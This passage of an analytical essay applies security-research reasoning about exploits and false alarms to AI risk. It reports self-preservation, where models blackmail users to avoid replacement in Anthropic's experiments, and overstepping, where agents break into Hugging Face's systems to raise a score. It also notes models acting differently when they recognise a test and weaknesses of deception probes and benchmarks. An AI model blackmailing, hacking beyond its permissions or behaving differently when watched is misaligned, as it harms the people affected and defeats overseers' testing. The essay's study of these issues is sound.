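Suppose, with invented figures, that the exploit costs $50,000, the most an attacker could earn is $1 million, and λ and δ are equal. The left side is 0.05. If the exploit would reach another 20 percent of the computers, the right side is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the attacker should build it. If it would reach another 4 percent, the right side is 0.02, and the attacker should wait. If it only works on computers the attacker can already break into, the right side is zero, and the exploit is not worth building at any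 price.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on more than two million records from the antivirus company Symantec, each pairing one attack on a computer with the next. The second attack usually used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent of pairs used the same flaw. Attackers rarely used two different flaws in the same version of a program. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no work to write.

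The data fit the model only loosely. The results for server software were mixed, and the full statistical model explained only about 13 percent of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks reached. Allodi and colleagues acknowledged that a shortage of skilled exploit writers might produce the same pattern. They also limited the theory to criminals who attack computers in bulk. A spy agency with one target may pay for an exploit that reaches a single extra machine.

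This kind of doubt is justified only while attackers have an easier route. Once people patch the flaw that criminals have been using, the next easiest one becomes worth the effort.

### Falling costs and slow repairs

The cost C can also fall. In the example, an exploit for the flaw that reaches another 4 percent of computers is not worth building at $50,000. If someone publishes code that cuts the cost to $10,000, the left side drops to 0.01 and the exploit becomes worth building. The MD5 doubters overlooked this possibility when they treated each obstacle as permanent.

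How long a doubter can safely wait depends on how long the repair takes. RSA Laboratories advised against MD5 eight years before the first full collision, yet one of Microsoft's services was still signing with MD5 eight years after the collision. Someone could have been right that the attack was years away and still have started the repair too late. With Badlock, by contrast, most companies could wait for their usual monthly update with little risk.

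### Applying the questions to the blackmail experiments

Anthropic's experiments showed that models would use email for blackmail, which their safety training was meant to prevent. The ability itself was not new, since an agent with an email account can already send any message. But Microsoft treats a Windows flaw as serious if it crosses a boundary the company has promised to defend, even if the attacker gains little else, and by that standard the blackmail was a real failure.

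Most of the test's conditions are ordinary. Companies replace their models often, inboxes contain secrets, and people already give agents access to their email. Tom's Hardware mentions one OpenClaw agent that wiped the inbox of an AI executive at Meta. But the researchers had also blocked the harmless ways to avoid replacement, which is unusual. In a critic's more realistic version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one of 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 percent. It was reasonable to doubt that office agents would often blackmail people, and the 96 percent blackmail rate in the original test did not refute that doubt.

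Anyone who called the experiments fake was wrong. Anthropic had published its code, and outsiders could use it to reproduce the behaviour. Models from several developers behaved similarly, so the result did not depend on a quirk of one company's training.

The idea of a work-averse attacker is much less reassuring here than it is for Spectre. A criminal may need weeks to write an exploit, but a model can write a threatening email in seconds, so C is close to zero. The experiments also could not show whether a model would prefer an easier route, because the researchers had deliberately removed the easy routes. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence, because the agents could have accepted a lower score with far less work but spent days on the attack instead. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Scientific American that breaking into another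 firm's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

Attacks on MD5 became easier as they needed fewer computations. The nearest equivalent for AI is how much a researcher has to arrange before a model misbehaves, and the evidence on whether this is falling is mixed. Newer Claude models rarely blackmail anyone in the original scenario, but the agents in the 2026 incidents did serious harm without such an elaborate set-up.

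Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never blackmail anyone, but a company can immediately require a person to approve an agent's outgoing email. According to Scientific American, OpenAI has added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Measures like these are easy enough to be worth taking even if the probability of harm is low.

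In mid-2025, it was reasonable to doubt that blackmail by AI agents was common or imminent, but not that it was possible. There was also no good reason to give an agent unsupervised access to a company's email on the assumption that its training would prevent blackmail.

### Where the comparison with security fails

A software flaw does nothing until someone decides to exploit it, so a doubter can ask who would bother. An AI model may be both the flaw and the attacker. It doesn't need the motives of a criminal or a hostile government, because an instruction or a habit learned in training can be enough to make it attack. The lack of an obvious human attacker is therefore less reassuring than it was for Badlock. But a developer can read a model's logs, retrain it or switch it off, and nobody has that kind of control over a criminal gang.

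A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4 often appeared to do, and change its behaviour. The OpenSSL bug leaked memory in the same way whoever sent the request. An AI test that finds no problem is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a failed attempt to exploit a server.

The number of runs matters too. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks. Researchers who ran a few hundred tests would almost certainly miss it. Across three million real tasks, the chance that it happens at least once is:

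```
1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000  ≈  95%
```

Very low failure rates therefore deserve more concern than in a product that few people use. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses, so failures can come in clusters, as they did on the message board at OpenAI. But a behaviour that recurs across millions of runs is hard to miss for long. The absence of known Spectre attacks is ambiguous because a single spy could use Spectre quietly, whereas if agents routinely blackmailed office workers, some of those workers would complain. A long period without such complaints would therefore be better evidence of safety than an equally long period without known Spectre attacks.

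Models also change faster than most software. Some devices were still vulnerable to Heartbleed after three years, but an AI company may withdraw a model before outsiders have finished studying it. This weakens the case for acting on an old result about a particular model. A reassuring result goes out of date just as quickly, because the next model may have new abilities and behave differently.

The last difference is that a repair to a model is harder to verify. OpenSSL's programmers added a check on the length of a message, and anyone could read the new code and confirm that it worked. Blackmail by a model does not come from a comparable line of code, so developers train the model on examples and hope that the lesson carries over to other situations. They can confirm that it does only by testing more situations. This is a reason to start work on a tendency before it has caused harm, and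 to limit what agents can do in the meantime. It also makes it harder for a developer to show that an earlier warning no longer applies.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Security has separate terms for a flaw, a proof of concept and an attack in the wild. Research on AI misbehaviour has no such agreed vocabulary, so a striking experiment can be mistaken for evidence of something it did not test. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed three levels of evidence to address this.

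| Evidence | What researchers can claim | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | In a particular test, the model does this at a particular rate | Monitoring, further research, disclosure by the developer |
| Functional | In realistic use, the behaviour consistently causes a harmful effect | Limits on deployment, outside regulation |
| Causal | A particular factor produces the behaviour, as interventions confirm | Safety arguments that must hold in new situations |

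Researchers do not have to reach the levels in order. A study can establish a narrow cause without showing any real-world harm. Gupta and colleagues argue that words like "deception" and "self-preservation" suggest causal evidence about a model's goals, while most studies that use them have only behavioural evidence.

They supported this with their own measurements. Some of these concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers usually measure it by asking a second model to score each answer from 0 to 100 and counting scores below 30 as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers in different ways. For one set, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which model did the scoring and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.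 For another, counting scores of exactly 30 was alone enough to raise the rate from 27 to 42 percent.

The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless material. When trained on unpopular tastes in art and music, it gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies, or 5.9 percent. When trained on innocent questions with an excrement theme, it did so in 4.5 percent. An earlier study had reported 4.0 percent after training on malicious code. Part of the effect that researchers attribute to malicious training may therefore come from unusual training of any kind.

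A third experiment concerned probes, simple programs meant to detect when a model is lying by reading its internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes on false statements that were not meant to deceive anyone, such as sarcasm or an actor reciting a line. The probes raised false alarms at least 87 percent of the time on those two kinds of text. They did much better when the model was translating somebody else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe raised false alarms in 96 percent of cases and the other in 4 percent. These results apply only to two probes on one model, but a company that monitored an AI system with such a probe would soon have the same problem as a security team with too many alerts.

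Existing tests have faults too. The team found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in a benchmark called DeceptionBench left out a fact the model needed to recognize that it was being asked to deceive. In one, a client asks an assistant to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Only the scoring model is told that the donation never happened.

Judged by these levels, the blackmail study has good behavioural evidence, with 100 runs per model and stated rates. It also has narrow causal evidence, because blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. This identifies a cause in the prompt but doesn't establish that the models wanted to survive. The study has almost no functional evidence, since nobody tested whether agents in ordinary offices blackmail people. The 2026 incidents had real victims, but two incidents can't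 establish that a behaviour causes harm "consistently".

One objection is that nobody should wait for that kind of consistency if the harm could be catastrophic. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. Gupta and colleagues agree that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and they think the right threshold for acting depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. But they reject describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled.

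React2Shell supports this division. React's developers were right to issue an urgent warning before there were any known victims, and they did not exaggerate.

### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

Critics of AI safety research often say it has raised too many false alarms, and their favourite example is GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced this model, which could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". People usually remember the decision as a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

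Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking attention. The EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold it but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. As with Badlock, outsiders could not check the warning.

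OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then it had evidence that the final release would make little difference. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the model's text was, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72. Another group showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

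GPT-2 was a mild false alarm. The feared wave of fake text did not arrive that year, but OpenAI had warned about spam and disinformation rather than catastrophe, and it softened its warnings as evidence came in. Researchers had to wait nine months for a model that others were already learning to copy. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was probably about right when he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

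### Checking the claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic also withheld a model, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This reminded many people of GPT-2, but The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic had offered far more evidence. The model had found a 27-year-old bug that could crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, it had produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

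Those were Anthropic's own figures, but this time outsiders could test the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Quinn reported for the website Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, put the odds at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

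The most thorough check was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treated building exploits and finding flaws as separate skills. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

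The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, the number of severe flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false positives and a better sense of which flaws were severe.

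Epoch AI concluded that the claims were not just hype, and that criminals with access to such a model would force everyone to patch much faster. In the work-averse model's terms, Mythos lowers C. Mosk found that attackers exploited no more of the participating companies' flaws than before. As with Spectre, this could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than it looked.

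### Warnings about catastrophe

The charge is harder to settle when the warning is about human extinction. It grew louder in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the blackmail study, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called such predictions self-promotion disguised as self-criticism and complained that journalists repeated the numbers without asking for evidence. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, so people treated its employees as the natural experts on whether its products would kill everyone.

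Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that many of the people who give these warnings gave them before they had companies to promote. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

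Alexander has the stronger argument about motive. But sincere people can be wrong, and a survey measures what researchers believe, not whether they have good grounds for it. Jones is right that a round number is not evidence. Another laboratory cannot reproduce an estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction the way Trail of Bits reproduced CTS's attacks.

Jones also wrote that none of the predicted disasters had happened. That would count against the predictions if their deadlines had passed, but this is not true of the best-known ones. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development nor that year's one-sentence statement on extinction gave a date. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043. Sceptics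 may fairly reply that a warning without a deadline can never be proved wrong, which makes it hard to know when to stop listening.

Some proposals for regulation misjudged the danger. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended outside audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations, and wanted developers to withdraw any they could not prove trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, without disaster. An overly strict rule is different from a failed prediction, but people are likely to remember both as false alarms.

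The GPT-2 announcement was still affecting how people heard warnings seven years later. On 24 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, The Guardian published *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, in which an AI researcher recalled his annoyance at the announcement. He suggested that investors who hear how dangerous AI is will also hear how powerful it is. His caution was reasonable, since OpenAI had an interest in how people saw the incident. But the break-in was real, and outside investigators did not publish their own account of it until August.

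One remedy is to shorten that delay. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an unsigned essay, proposes a permanent group of public laboratories that could begin testing a company's claims within days and finish the detailed work within weeks. Such a group could have told people in February 2019 how convincing GPT-2's text was. A forecast of extinction would be much harder to test, but the group could test the abilities and tendencies the forecast depends on.
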